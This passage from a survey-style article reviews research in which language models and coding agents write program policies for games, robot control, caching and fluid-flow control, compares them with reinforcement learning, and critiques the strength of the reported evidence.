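Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to LunarLander, a small game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, in *Code Evolution for Control*. The policy observes eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and either fires one of three engines or does nothing. The researchers asked whether evolved code can match reinforcement learning, which way to prompt the model works best, and whether the code is easier to interpret than a network.

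All three prompting methods used GPT-4o and a population of ten programs. The FunSearch prompt shows programs ordered from worse to better and asks the model to continue the series. EoH uses five instructions, such as combining two parents or changing only the parameters. EvoEngineer adds episode statistics, an analysis of failures and hints about the task. A landing counts as successful if the reward is at least 200.

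| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | −200 | 0% |
| FunSearch prompt | about 45 | 9.1 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6.2 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 66.6 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% |
| PPO, 1 million steps | none | 214 | 60% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the evolved policy lands more reliably than PPO, although its average reward is lower. The evidence for this is thin. The evolved policy's 70 percent landing rate comes from a single long run, and they score programs on only ten episodes, where the difference between 70 and 60 percent is one landing. PPO also ran with default settings.

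They also describe EvoEngineer's lead over the other prompts as sevenfold. That ratio means little because random play scores −200, not zero. Relative to random play, EvoEngineer gained 267 points and the FunSearch prompt gained 209. Results also varied a lot between runs. Richer feedback probably helps, but EvoEngineer's prompt also contained hints about the task, so some of the gain may come from human knowledge.

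The best policy, in a simplified version with plainer words, works like this:

```
if height > 0.6:
    if falling faster than 1.0: fire main engine
    if tilting: fire a side engine to correct it
else if height > 0.2:
    if falling faster than 0.5: fire main engine
    if off to one side and drifting further: correct the drift
    if tilting: correct it
else:
    if falling faster than 0.2: fire main engine
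    if off to one side: correct the position
otherwise: do nothing
```

The program takes the first action whose condition holds. A reader can see that it allows less speed as the ground gets closer, and that it ignores horizontal position above a height of 0.6. The full program has 59 lines, including cases for rotation and for legs that have touched the ground. Guo and colleagues compare those 59 lines with the roughly 10,000 parameters of the PPO network, but their only evidence on interpretability is line counts and their own reading of the code. They say that longer evolution shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, but their results table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter runs.

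### Showing the model what happened

MLES, the system that Hu and colleagues built, gives a multimodal model pictures of the parent policies' behavior, because the model can't tell from a score of −50 whether the spacecraft tipped over or ran into the ground. For a game with a still background, the picture can stack frames from one episode in a single image, and for a vehicle it can show the path on a map. One instruction is to find a flaw in the behavior and change the logic behind it, and another is to adjust important parameters. Two other instructions, given without pictures, are to write a policy that differs from its parents and to generalize from what the parents share.

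Hu and colleagues tested MLES on LunarLander and on Car Racing, where the policy has to steer from a 96×96-pixel image. Each run used GPT-4o-mini, a population of 16 and 2,000 model requests. They trained PPO for the same number of episodes as the programs used. In the table, a lander score above 1.00 means a successful landing from every starting position, and a racing score of 100 means a flawless drive on every track. All figures except the seed's are averages of five runs.

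| Method | Lander, training starts | Lander, new starts | Racing, training tracks | Racing, new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| EoH (no pictures) | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

MLES and PPO each lead in two columns, so "comparable" is fair. The comparison with EoH is the best evidence of the pictures' effect, because both systems use the same evolutionary loop and starting programs. The pictures made little difference on the lander but added 17 points on new racing tracks. The racing result is more impressive because the evolved program has to find the road in an image itself. It does this with OpenCV, an image-processing library, before deciding how to steer, accelerate and brake.

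EoH also did far better in Hu and colleagues' experiment than in Guo and colleagues', where it averaged close to zero on the lander with a larger model. The two experiments used different scoring scales, and Hu and colleagues gave EoH a seed program and over 40 times as many model calls. This suggests that Guo and colleagues' ranking of prompts may hold only for very short searches.

Results also depend on the seed. Without one, MLES with GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.667 on the lander, about where the seeded runs began, though it still reached 92 in racing. The newer GPT-5-mini, also without a seed, scored 1.013 on the lander and 100 in racing, so a better model can replace some of the knowledge people supply in the seed. Someone still has to design a useful picture for each new task.

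A search run on Car Racing cost about $0.42 in model fees. It reached a score of 95 in 3 hours 16 minutes, compared with 12 hours for PPO on the same laptop-class machine.

### Code as the best response to other players

In a game against an opponent, the score of a policy depends on who else is playing. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) is a standard method for such games, and it builds up a set of policies as follows:

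1. Play every policy in the set against every other and record the average results in a table.
2. From the table, compute an equilibrium mix σ, which gives each policy a probability such that no policy in the set can do better against the mix.
3. Find a new policy that does as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mix: π* = argmax E[u(π, π′)], where π′ comes from σ and u is the payoff.
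4. Add the new policy to the set and repeat.

For example, if the set contains only "always rock", the best response is "always paper". The equilibrium of those two is to always play paper, so the next best response is "always scissors". With all three in the set, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no policy can beat it.

Step 3 normally means training a neural network from scratch over millions of games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, replaces this training with having Gemini 2.5 Pro write a Python program. Since the opponents are also programs, the prompt can include their source code or an English summary of it, and the model can look for weaknesses before any games are played. The final strategy is still a mix of programs, so understanding it means reading each one that has a substantial probability.

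Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of writing the response. In zero-shot prompting, the model writes one program and the system accepts it. In refinement, a program that loses to the mix goes back to the model with its result, up to ten times. AlphaEvolve runs an evolutionary search with several separate populations and scores each program by its expected payoff against the mix.

They tested the methods on two repeated games: 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions, and 100 hands of Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, against a near-perfect solver and two simple players. "Worst loss" in the table is the average loss to the most damaging opponent.

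| How the system finds a response | RPS: average return | RPS: worst loss | Poker: average return | Poker: worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Refinement | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

In poker, more search improved both the average return and the worst loss. In rock-paper-scissors, AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst loss but a much lower average return. Hennes and colleagues explain that the equilibrium mix used in the objective gives little weight to weak opponents, so a powerful search is barely rewarded for exploiting them. This lowers the average return because many of the competition programs are weak.

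The results also depended on what the prompt said about the opponents. For rock-paper-scissors, the prompts behind the refinement row contained the opponents' source code, while those behind the other code rows contained English descriptions. Zero-shot prompting did much worse with source code than with descriptions, perhaps because it is hard to understand several programs in one attempt. When the prompt contained nothing about the opponents, the average return was still 135, but the worst loss rose to 614.

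The neural baseline is too weak for a useful comparison, because it lost 109 points per match at rock-paper-scissors, where random play would average about zero. A better comparison is an older self-play learner based on regret minimization, which had an average return of 164.8 and a worst loss of 16.3, beating every code method in the table on both measures. Gemma 3 27B, a language model that chose each throw directly, averaged 193.2 but needed 1,000 model calls per game.

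The best single rock-paper-scissors program averaged 238.3, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition. It contains 32 predictors, each based on a different theory of how the opponent plays, and weights their votes by the fifth power of their recent success. Two past winners, Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, also keep large sets of predictors but use only the most successful one. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably contained strategies for this game, though it could not have contained the particular mixes of opponents. A person can read each of the 32 predictors, but would need the record of the previous 599 throws to work out the program's move on throw 600.

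The best poker program is easier to follow. It estimates how often the opponent folds and computes the value of a raise approximately as

p(fold) · pot + (1 − p(fold)) · expected result if the opponent calls

The program bluffs with any hand against a player who always folds, because p(fold) approaches 1. It raises only with strong hands if the player never folds, because the first term then falls to zero.

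### Keeping a pool of rivals

*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the equilibrium calculation and requires each new program to beat a pool of earlier ones. The game is a form of sumo in which two balls try to knock each other out of a ring. At first the pool contains only a random player. Later, the language model receives the three highest-rated programs and writes a new one, which plays against members of the pool. A second prompt is used to turn the match records into a list of flaws and suggested changes, and the language model then revises the code. A program joins the pool once it wins more than 60 percent of its matches.

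After 20 rounds, the final program won every recorded match against programs from three simpler prompting methods. The strongest of these programs had practiced only against a random player, so the result is mainly evidence for practicing against better opponents. Lv and colleagues did not test a neural agent.

Their system is meant to choose varied opponents, picking each program with a probability that depends on its Elo rating, the scale used in chess. The published formula makes this probability proportional to e^R, where R is the rating. A program rated 10 points higher is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be picked, so the top program would play almost every match unless the implementation rescales the ratings.

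Li and colleagues turned to code for their capture-the-flag system, FAMOU, because the reinforcement learning policies they trained could not beat their handwritten ones. FAMOU adds each new champion to the set of opponents and doubles the weight of the opponent it does worst against. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, FAMOU's programs won 74 percent of games against opponents from training and 62 percent against new ones. Programs from ShinkaEvolve, a general code-evolution system with fixed opponents, won 78 percent against the training opponents but only 34 percent against new ones. FAMOU used more computation than ShinkaEvolve for the same number of rounds. At a 2026 competition, one of FAMOU's strategies took first place with physical boats and third in simulation.

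### Programs that depend on an opponent's code

A program can also take its opponent's source code as input while it plays. Game theorists call a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose both players submit this program:

```
if opponent's code == my code:
    cooperate
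else:
    defect
```

Both cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other program would then defect too. But renaming one variable makes the test fail. FairBot, a theoretical program from 2014, avoids this weakness by cooperating if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play, each one's choice depends on the other's, but they both cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here P is "both programs cooperate". A proof of P would make both programs cooperate, and the system can prove this, so it can prove P.

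Proofs about arbitrary programs are impossible in general, so Lin and colleagues use a language model, o4-mini, as an approximate reader of the opponent's code. The model writes a policy in response, then revises it using errors and match results. The two sides take turns doing this. The method is weaker than program equilibrium because the model reads the opponent's code only while writing the policy, and the finished policy doesn't read it during play.

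In the hardest of Lin and colleagues' three matrix games, both players get 11 if they both choose the first action, but −30 if one of them chooses the second action instead. Agents that learn by trial and error tend to avoid the first action because mistakes are penalized so heavily. The programs chose it immediately. In a grid world where two agents must pick up food together, results were unstable and got worse in the later steps. Lin and colleagues return the best pair of programs found at any step, which helps but may also select a pair that scored well by luck.

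### Caches and network traffic

Policies of this kind also run inside ordinary computer systems. A web cache, for instance, keeps copies of popular files and has to choose one to delete when it is full. PolicySmith, from *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), evolves the rule for that choice. People choose the data structures in advance, and GPT-4o-mini writes one function that scores each file. The cache deletes the file with the lowest score.

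The search started from two one-line rules, one that deletes the least recently used file and one that deletes the least frequently used. Each of 20 rounds produced 25 candidates, and the best two so far became the examples for the next round. Dwivedula and colleagues ran eight such searches, each on a single recording of real storage traffic. Every rule matched or beat all 14 existing methods on the recording used in its search. The best rule for the first dataset also beat all 14 on 48 percent of that dataset's 105 recordings. On average, though, an existing method called GDSF still did better. The eight searches cost about $7 in model fees.

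That rule is 21 lines long. It starts with 20 points per access, subtracts points for age and size, and then applies bonuses and penalties, such as −25 for a file among the largest quarter. Each line is clear, but nothing explains why the numbers are 20 and 25. One line appears to compare the time of a file's last access with a typical age, which is a different quantity. If "ages" does hold ages, as its name suggests, the penalty on that line would rarely apply once the cache had been running for a while. A reader can find such a line in minutes, but has no reason to look for it if the rule scores well.

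Dwivedula and colleagues also generated 100 rules for congestion control, which decides how much data a computer sends before waiting for confirmation. These rules run inside the Linux kernel, where a mistake can crash the machine, so each had to pass the kernel's automatic verifier. At first 63 percent passed, whereas 92 percent of the caching rules had compiled. Another 19 percent passed after the model received the error messages. The verifier checks only that a program is safe to run, and the accepted programs varied widely in performance, using from 23 to 98 percent of the available bandwidth. The experiment tested feasibility and did not compare the rules with existing congestion-control methods.

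### Where the loop breaks

Noise in the scores is probably the most serious problem, because every other step depends on them. Li and colleagues first scored their programs on three games per opponent. When they replayed programs for 20 to 40 games, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Selecting parents by the short test was therefore close to choosing at random. The highest of several hundred noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck.

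To fix this, they use three games for rough sorting and 20 per opponent to confirm a champion. Without the longer test, the final score fell from 0.521 to 0.385, which is lower than the score with all three of their additions removed. A plausible reason is that false champions entered the pool of opponents. However, they ran each of these variants only once.

Evolving programs takes more time and computation when the tests are long. In capture the flag, one full check against ten opponents took about ten hours, and the experiments used over 30,000 model calls. The problem is worse for robots because each episode is long and success comes only at the end. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping one leading program instead of a population. The model makes a chain of small edits to it, and the prompt lists earlier edits that failed so that the model doesn't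 repeat them. Each round also includes a larger rewrite and a combination of the two results.

Sygkounas and colleagues also have language models write the scoring program and vote on the best version, because success or failure alone gives the search little information. The resulting policies did better than two adapted evolutionary methods on a robot-arm puzzle and on household tasks. But the score then depends on a model's judgment, and a search can exploit any mistake in the scoring.

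Another way to get more use out of an evolutionary run is to evolve something that works in many games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) evolves the search procedure that a game-playing program uses to look ahead, and reports that the procedure transfers to hundreds of games without further tuning.

Loss of diversity causes long periods without progress. Scores in FAMOU's runs typically stayed flat and then jumped, in one case from 0.377 to 0.617 at round 200 of 400. Some jumps came after round 300, so a flat curve doesn't prove that a search is finished. *From Language Models to Control Policies* points out that the classical remedy for an unlucky random search is to restart from scratch, but each restart repeats the early rounds.

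Programs also tend to grow. The capture-the-flag strategies are between 500 and 1,700 lines long, and PolicyEvolve's winner was longer than the programs it beat. The scores in these systems count rewards, wins or cache misses and don't penalize length, so a useless branch remains as long as it does no harm. Adding a predictor or a special case is also an easy way for a model to respond to a reported failure. Subtracting a small penalty per line from the score would favor shorter programs, at the risk of removing code that handles rare but important situations.

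## Coding agents that revise a policy from replays and logs

In evolutionary code search, fixed software outside the language model chooses which programs to run, which to keep and what goes into the next prompt. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results over many steps, so it can make most of these choices itself. It usually works on one program instead of a population, and it can investigate why that program failed before changing it.

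### Atari programs from execution traces

An early system for Atari games gave the model less freedom. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, revise Python policies for Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. A separate tool converted each screen into a list of objects with positions, sizes and velocities, so the policies did not have to interpret pixels. The researchers split each policy into functions and described each function's job in comments. In Pong, one function predicts where the ball will reach the paddle's side and another moves the paddle. The initial policy moved the paddle up or down at random.

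Each game got 20 rounds of revision:

1. Play a short stretch of the game and record what goes into and comes out of each function. This execution trace covers 400 steps in Pong, 300 in Breakout and only 15 in Space Invaders, because it has to fit in the model's prompt.
2. Play a longer test game of about 4,000 steps and turn the score into a sentence of feedback, with the number of points still missing and a suggestion about what to improve.
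3. Send the code, the trace and the feedback to the model, which rewrites the functions.

In plainer words, the best Pong program predicts the ball's path like this:

```
time = (140 - ball_x) / speed_x
y = ball_y + speed_y * time
while y is above or below the court:
    reflect y off that wall
```

The paddle is at x = 140, so a ball at x = 100 moving right by 4 per step will reach it in 10 steps. When the ball is moving away, the time is negative, so the formula gives roughly the place where the ball last left the paddle, and the paddle stays there.

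Traces also let the model recover facts it had not been given. Kuang and colleagues left out of the instructions the position of Breakout's right wall. In one trace, the ball was at x = 152 moving right, and a step later it was at x = 146 moving left. From this, the model added a wall at x = 152 to the program.

The table gives scores and training times. DQN is an older neural method that learns to estimate the value of each action.

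| Game | Revised program | PPO | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 1,669 |

The programs took 52 to 89 percent less time than PPO and up to 98 percent less than DQN. The difference depends on the baseline, though. Kuang and colleagues note that a fast neural implementation with 32 parallel games reaches a score of about 450 in Breakout in 33 minutes. The programs also benefited from information that the networks lacked, including the object lists and comments on strategy, such as the advantage of tunneling to Breakout's valuable top bricks.

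The best Pong score was 7 with feedback from the short stretches alone and 21 with the full-game feedback. The researchers added the full-game score and the written advice at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But a short trace can miss important parts of a game. In Breakout, for instance, the ball speeds up once it hits the higher rows, which may not happen in the first 300 steps.

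The Pong program grew from 49 lines to 131 and contains a comment that would mislead readers about which way the paddle moves. According to the comment, the paddle should move down when its y-coordinate is greater than the target's. But y increases toward the bottom of the screen, so the paddle has to move up. Since the program wins 21–0, the action labeled "down" evidently moves the paddle up.

### One agent runs the whole loop

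Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, gave the agent much more to do. Weng maintains EnvPool, a library of game environments, and wanted cheap programs for testing it. When Weng simply asked Codex for a Breakout strategy, the result was mediocre. A low score alone doesn't show whether the strategy is bad, the program has misread the screen or the test itself is faulty. Weng therefore asked the agent, running GPT-5.4, to maintain a full experimental loop:

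1. Probe the environment by trying each action and inspecting the observations.
2. Write state detectors, which are functions that turn pixels or bytes of game memory into quantities such as the ball's position.
3. Write a policy and play full episodes with it.
4. Log the score, settings and number of environment steps of every trial, and make videos.
5. Inspect the failures and edit the part of the program that caused them.
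6. Simplify the code and rerun earlier tests to check that nothing has broken.

Weng calls this process heuristic learning. The language model's weights stay fixed while the agent improves a small software project containing the policy, detectors, tests and notes. The logs and notes work as a memory, so the agent can look up which ideas have already failed. GPT-4 could not design a probe or run a test of its own when its revisions of the DoorKey program stalled in 2024.

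### Breakout from 99 points to 864

Breakout has two successive walls of bricks worth 432 points each, so the maximum score is 864. Codex first located the ball and paddle on the screen by their colors. It then searched the game's 128 bytes of memory for values that changed as they moved. Its first policy aimed the paddle at the ball's predicted landing point and scored 99. A later version, with no extra offset for digging tunnels, scored 387.

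The 387-point program was very good at returning the ball, but the ball had settled into a repeating path that hit no more bricks. More accurate aim would not have helped. Codex looked at the video and the last few dozen steps and found that nothing was disturbing the path. It added a rule roughly like this:

```
if no reward for 1,024 steps:
    offset = next of (+12, -12, +6, -6), changing every 256 steps
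    aim = predicted landing point + offset
```

The offsets, measured in pixels, make the ball hit a different part of the paddle and leave at a different angle, which breaks the loop. The score rose to 507.

The next problem was a fast ball that had already dropped to the paddle's level. The program aimed six steps ahead of such a ball, so the paddle overshot. Codex shortened the lead:

```
if ball is low and falling fast:
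    aim = ball_x + 3 * speed_x
```

This one change took the score from 507 to 839. The last 25 points were harder, and many of the changes Codex tried did nothing. The useful one concerned the loop-breaking offset, which was pulling the paddle out of position for the last few bricks. After the first wall, the offset now fades as the ball approaches:

```
if score >= 432:
    offset = offset * min(steps_until_arrival / 8, 1)
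```

An offset of 12 pixels shrinks to 6 when the ball is four steps away. Codex also added a two-pixel correction for the one-step delay between an action and the paddle's movement. The finished program scored 864 in all three test episodes.

Codex then replaced the memory reader with detectors that use only the image. This version scored 310, then 428, and reached 864 after seven episodes, or 14,504 environment steps. It reused a controller that Codex had already developed with access to game memory, so those steps cover only the change of input. Weng warns against reading the figure as the number of steps needed to learn Breakout from images.

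### A walking robot with a planner

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints that earns reward mainly for moving forward. Weng ruled out neural networks but did not suggest a control method. Codex's first gait moved each joint along a sine wave, with the left and right legs half a cycle apart, and scored an average of 2,291 over five random starts. Corrections for turning and some retuning raised the average to 3,025. Adding faster sine waves to reshape each leg's swing raised it to 3,162. A broad search over the parameters did not reliably improve on that.

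Codex then added short-horizon planning on top of the gait. At every step, the program samples dozens of short sequences of small corrections, c = (c₁, …, c_H), and simulates each one in a copy of the robot's physics. It picks the sequence with the best predicted result and applies only the first correction:

action = clip(gait + c₁, −1, 1)

The program then observes the robot again and replans, a method engineers call model predictive control. The first version with planning scored 3,636, and the best episode reached 6,146. When Weng reran the final program for five episodes, it averaged 6,006, within the usual range for neural agents on this task.

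Weng's log records 106,300 environment steps for the whole process, excluding steps simulated inside the planner. At an intermediate setting of 48 candidates of eight steps each, the program simulates 384 steps for every real one. Unlike a PPO network, it also needs an accurate physics model while it runs. The result is good evidence that the agent can build a strong controller when it has a simulator to plan with, but much weaker evidence that learning to walk takes less experience with code.

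Agents did far worse on Ant in another study. In *EvoPolicyGym*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 128 episodes on each of 16 control tasks and scored the programs on hidden episodes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 990 on Ant. The standard version of the task gives 1 point per step for staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so 990 is roughly what the robot would score by standing still. Weng's 106,300 steps equal about 106 full episodes, so the number of episodes probably doesn't explain the gap. Weng's local physics model and the instruction to keep raising the score are more likely reasons, though the two versions of the environment may also differ.

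### The same workflow on 57 Atari games

To check whether Breakout and Ant were just lucky choices, Weng ran the workflow on the standard set of 57 Atari games, three times per game with images as input and three times with game memory. All 342 runs used the same instructions and had no human help while running.

Atari scores are not comparable between games, so researchers usually convert them to a human-normalized score:

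(agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

A score of 1 means human level. After about a million environment steps, the median score across games was 0.32 for programs with images and 0.26 for programs with memory, clearly above both PPO baselines. By about 10 million steps, the two versions of PPO had higher medians, 0.88 and 0.92, compared with 0.81 for programs with images and 0.59 for programs with memory.

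The programs' final median was 0.83, using the better input mode for each game. This is about level with OpenAI's PPO2, at 0.80, and below CleanRL's PPO, at 0.98. Choosing the better mode after seeing the scores gives the programs two chances at each game. Weng also reports a median of 1.18 for the best single run per game, which gives them six chances. None of these figures accounts for the computation the agent used to read logs and write code.

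A median also doesn't show how much the methods differ on particular games. PPO stayed far ahead in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. The programs were relatively strong in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best run was a fixed sequence of moves that hardly responded to the game.

### Fluid flow at an equal simulation budget

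Simulating a fluid is slow, so the number of simulation steps largely determines how long it takes to find a controller. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, compared controllers written by a coding agent with neural agents on 13 flow-control tasks, including reducing the drag on a cylinder and calming the sloshing in a tank. On every task, the coding agent had the same number of simulation steps as the neural baseline. When it stopped a bad trial early, the steps already used still counted toward its total.

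Their loop resembles Weng's. The agent logs scores, action records, plots and failed ideas. At the end it removes parts of the controller one at a time to see which are necessary, then tests what remains on new starting conditions or longer runs. The rules forbid neural networks and copying the simulator to look ahead, so Weng's Ant planner would not have qualified.

Garnier and colleagues compared the best program on each task with the best of three neural methods (PPO, SAC and TD3). The program won on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel it cut drag by almost 40 percent, while the best network cut it by about 30 percent. On one of the cylinder tasks the program scored slightly below the best network. When the researchers ran that task for 400 steps instead of 80, the PPO controller became unstable, but the program and the SAC network did not.

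Tests that removed parts of the channel controller showed which ones it needs, which reading the code could not establish with certainty. The controller measures the flow along and toward each wall, rescales both readings relative to the rest of the wall, and sets each actuator from a weighted sum of the two. The score fell to between 0.02 and 0.05 without the rescaling, and to between 0.10 and 0.16 without the reading along the wall.

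Not all 13 programs are feedback controllers. The one for mixing a fluid alternates between two actions every 42 steps, and another follows a fixed schedule defined by 18 numbers. Both are very easy to read, but they can't react if the flow changes unexpectedly because they don't use their sensors.

Most of these results come from GPT-5.5 running in Codex. Garnier and colleagues also tried other agents on the seven smaller tasks. The average normalized scores were 1.13 for GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.5 cost $11.90 per task in model fees and Opus 4.7 cost $12.79. Fable 5 had the lowest cost per unit of score, at $9.13, compared with $10.53 for GPT-5.5 and $14.53 for Opus 4.7.

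The agents could also adapt a program to a harder version of its task by starting from the old code and ledger. A controller for the flow around a cylinder was no use when moved unchanged to a faster flow, scoring −0.62, but it scored 0.24 after limited further search. A controller for heat convection improved from 0.50 to 0.69 in the same way.

Giving the agent more sensor data did not help on the cylinder task. With summaries of the whole flow field, including pressure and swirl, its best program scored −0.33, compared with −0.12 for the program that used the ordinary sensors and about 0 for SAC. Garnier and colleagues suggest that the extra quantities enlarged the search space, which is plausible because the agent tried several of them and none consistently held up in validation. Extra readings also helped programs little on a convection task, where they did almost as well with 48 sensor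 readings as with 192 and got clearly worse only at 12. The TD3 network declined gradually as readings were removed.

### A controller for a falling film

The Shkadov task concerns a thin film of liquid running down a surface. Waves form in the film, and five jets have to flatten them. For each jet j, the program receives a window of flow-rate readings q from just upstream, where 1 is the undisturbed value. GPT-5.5's control law, with rounded constants, is:

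```
μ = mean(q) - 1
s = q_last - q_first
κ = q_middle - (q_first + q_last) / 2
l = q_last - 1

σ = μ - 0.585 s + 0.922 κ - 0.228 l

target(t) = -0.348 · 0.95^j · σ(t - 11) + 0.026
action(t) = 0.16 · target(t) + 0.84 · action(t - 1)
```

The four quantities at the top describe the piece of wave in the window. μ is the average excess flow, s is the slope from one end to the other, κ is positive when the middle bulges above the ends, and l is the excess at the last reading. The program combines them into a single number, σ.

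The other terms turn σ into an action:

- **−0.348** sets the strength of the response, and the minus sign makes the jet act against the disturbance.
- **0.95^j** makes each jet in the row respond 5 percent less strongly than the one before. The pseudocode has j − 1 as the exponent, which makes every response about 5 percent stronger.
- **t − 11** makes the jet use a reading from 11 steps ago, because the wave needs time to travel from the sensors to the jet.
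- **0.026** is a small constant push. The program also sets any target between −0.05 and 0.05 to zero, so the jets stay off when the film is flat.
- **0.16 and 0.84** smooth the action by moving it only 16 percent of the way to the target at each step.

Suppose a bump passes with readings of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 at the start, middle and end of the window, and an average of 1.1. Then μ is 0.1, κ is 0.2 and the other two are zero, so σ is about 0.28. Eleven steps later, the first jet's target is about −0.07.

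Garnier and colleagues argue that κ contributes most, so the shape of the wave is more informative than the amount of flow. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because μ has a larger weight and the two may vary by different amounts. Removing each term in turn, as they did for the channel, would be better evidence.

The agent later adapted this controller to ten jets by changing four numbers, and after about 500 episodes it beat the best neural baseline. The delay went from 11 steps to 8, the strength from 0.348 to 0.28, the smoothing from 0.84 to 0.90 and the factor for position from 0.95 to 1.03. The total lag barely changed, because the increased smoothing offset the shorter delay. A smoothing constant α adds an average lag of α / (1 − α) steps, which is about 5 for the old value and 9 for the new one, so the total is about 16 steps in the old controller and 17 in the new one. A person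 can work this out from the formula in a minute, but it would be much harder to find by comparing the weights of two networks.

### Which feedback made the difference

GPT-4's revisions stalled even though its prompts included execution traces, so traces alone cannot explain the later successes. None of the later experiments gave GPT-4 the newer tools or gave a newer model GPT-4's prompts, so the cause of those successes is still uncertain. But several experiments have changed one kind of feedback at a time.

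The best evidence that detailed replays help comes from programming contests. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs for 12 games from past contests at Tsinghua University and ranked the programs against the archived human entries. Claude Opus 5.5 reached first place in six games. In three games, the researchers tested another model, GLM-5.3, both with full replays of its test matches and with only the information of whether it had won. It earned a higher rating with the replays in all three.

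An agent using GLM-5.3 used such feedback to improve its program for Dorado, a game in which two players mine gold and recruit heroes. The program was wasting heroes by sending several to one mine, which brings in no extra gold. The agent added a penalty for doing this, and changed the program to stop counting dead miners as present and to track when each mine was open. These changes took the program from 35th place to 14th. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes then took it to third, and it finally reached second. When some other edits dropped it below 40th, the agent went back to its best saved version.

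Coding agents benefit at least as much from running experiments as from reading records. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, had agents write controllers for several games, including an unpublished dungeon game that could not have been in the models' training data. Access to the running game raised success on unseen levels by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) similarly found that, for agents that build games, removing feedback from actual play hurt performance more than removing any single layer of the agent's memory.

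However, agents do not always test their work well. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agents ended themselves, they never tried the final program on a new level. Huang and Xiao paused some sessions and continued each one in two copies, one with the old test levels and one with new levels. With Claude Fable 5, the copy with new levels scored higher in all nine completed pairs, by 12.4 points on average. New levels did not clearly help Claude Opus 5, which was mostly near the maximum score already, or Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes never ran the tests.

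Better models probably explain much of the change since 2024. In the same dungeon game with the same instructions, the success rate rose from 39 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 to 85 percent with Fable 5, and from 86 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 98 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

A recording of earlier play seems to matter less when the agent can make its own attempts. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B write programs for browser games that it could observe only through screenshots, with up to eight one-minute attempts per run. Across 31 tasks, average progress was 32.3 percent whether the model started with a recording of play or a single image. The same model averaged 26.5 percent when it played directly, a difference that could be due to chance. In one surfing game with a target of 800 points, the model's first program scored 751 and its revision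 scored 893.

Running the agent for longer has brought limited gains. Yang and colleagues tripled the budget on four games where GLM-5.3 had done poorly. Two of the programs did not improve, and none reached first place. In one of the four games, Miracle, studying replays of other players' matches helped more than extra rounds. The agent placed 26th by studying its own matches, 19th with triple the budget, and 15th in a separate run that used other players' replays on the original budget. In another game, AntWar, using other players' replays gave a worse result, with the agent placing 19th instead of the fifth place it reached with its own.

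## When code policies match neural ones, and what makes the comparison fair

Many of the studies described so far report that a program's score is comparable to a neural agent's. Whether the comparison is fair depends on its purpose. If the goal is just a good controller, it doesn't matter that the program benefits from what the language model learned in pretraining. But a test of whether code is a better form for a policy than network weights has to remove that advantage, because otherwise the result also reflects the language model's knowledge. Most papers make the first kind of comparison, and some then draw conclusions about code itself.

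### What has to be equal

A fair comparison should hold the following equal, or at least report them:

- environment steps, including those spent on failed candidates and on tuning
- other computation, such as language-model tokens, network training and steps simulated inside a planner
- what the policy observes while it plays
- what the method knows beforehand, including the rules, the source code of the reward and anything the model remembers about the benchmark
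- how the score is chosen (an average over several runs, or the best run)
- the effort that went into tuning each side

| Comparison | Environment steps | What the programs observe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Car Racing | Same number of episodes | Screen image | Average of five runs |
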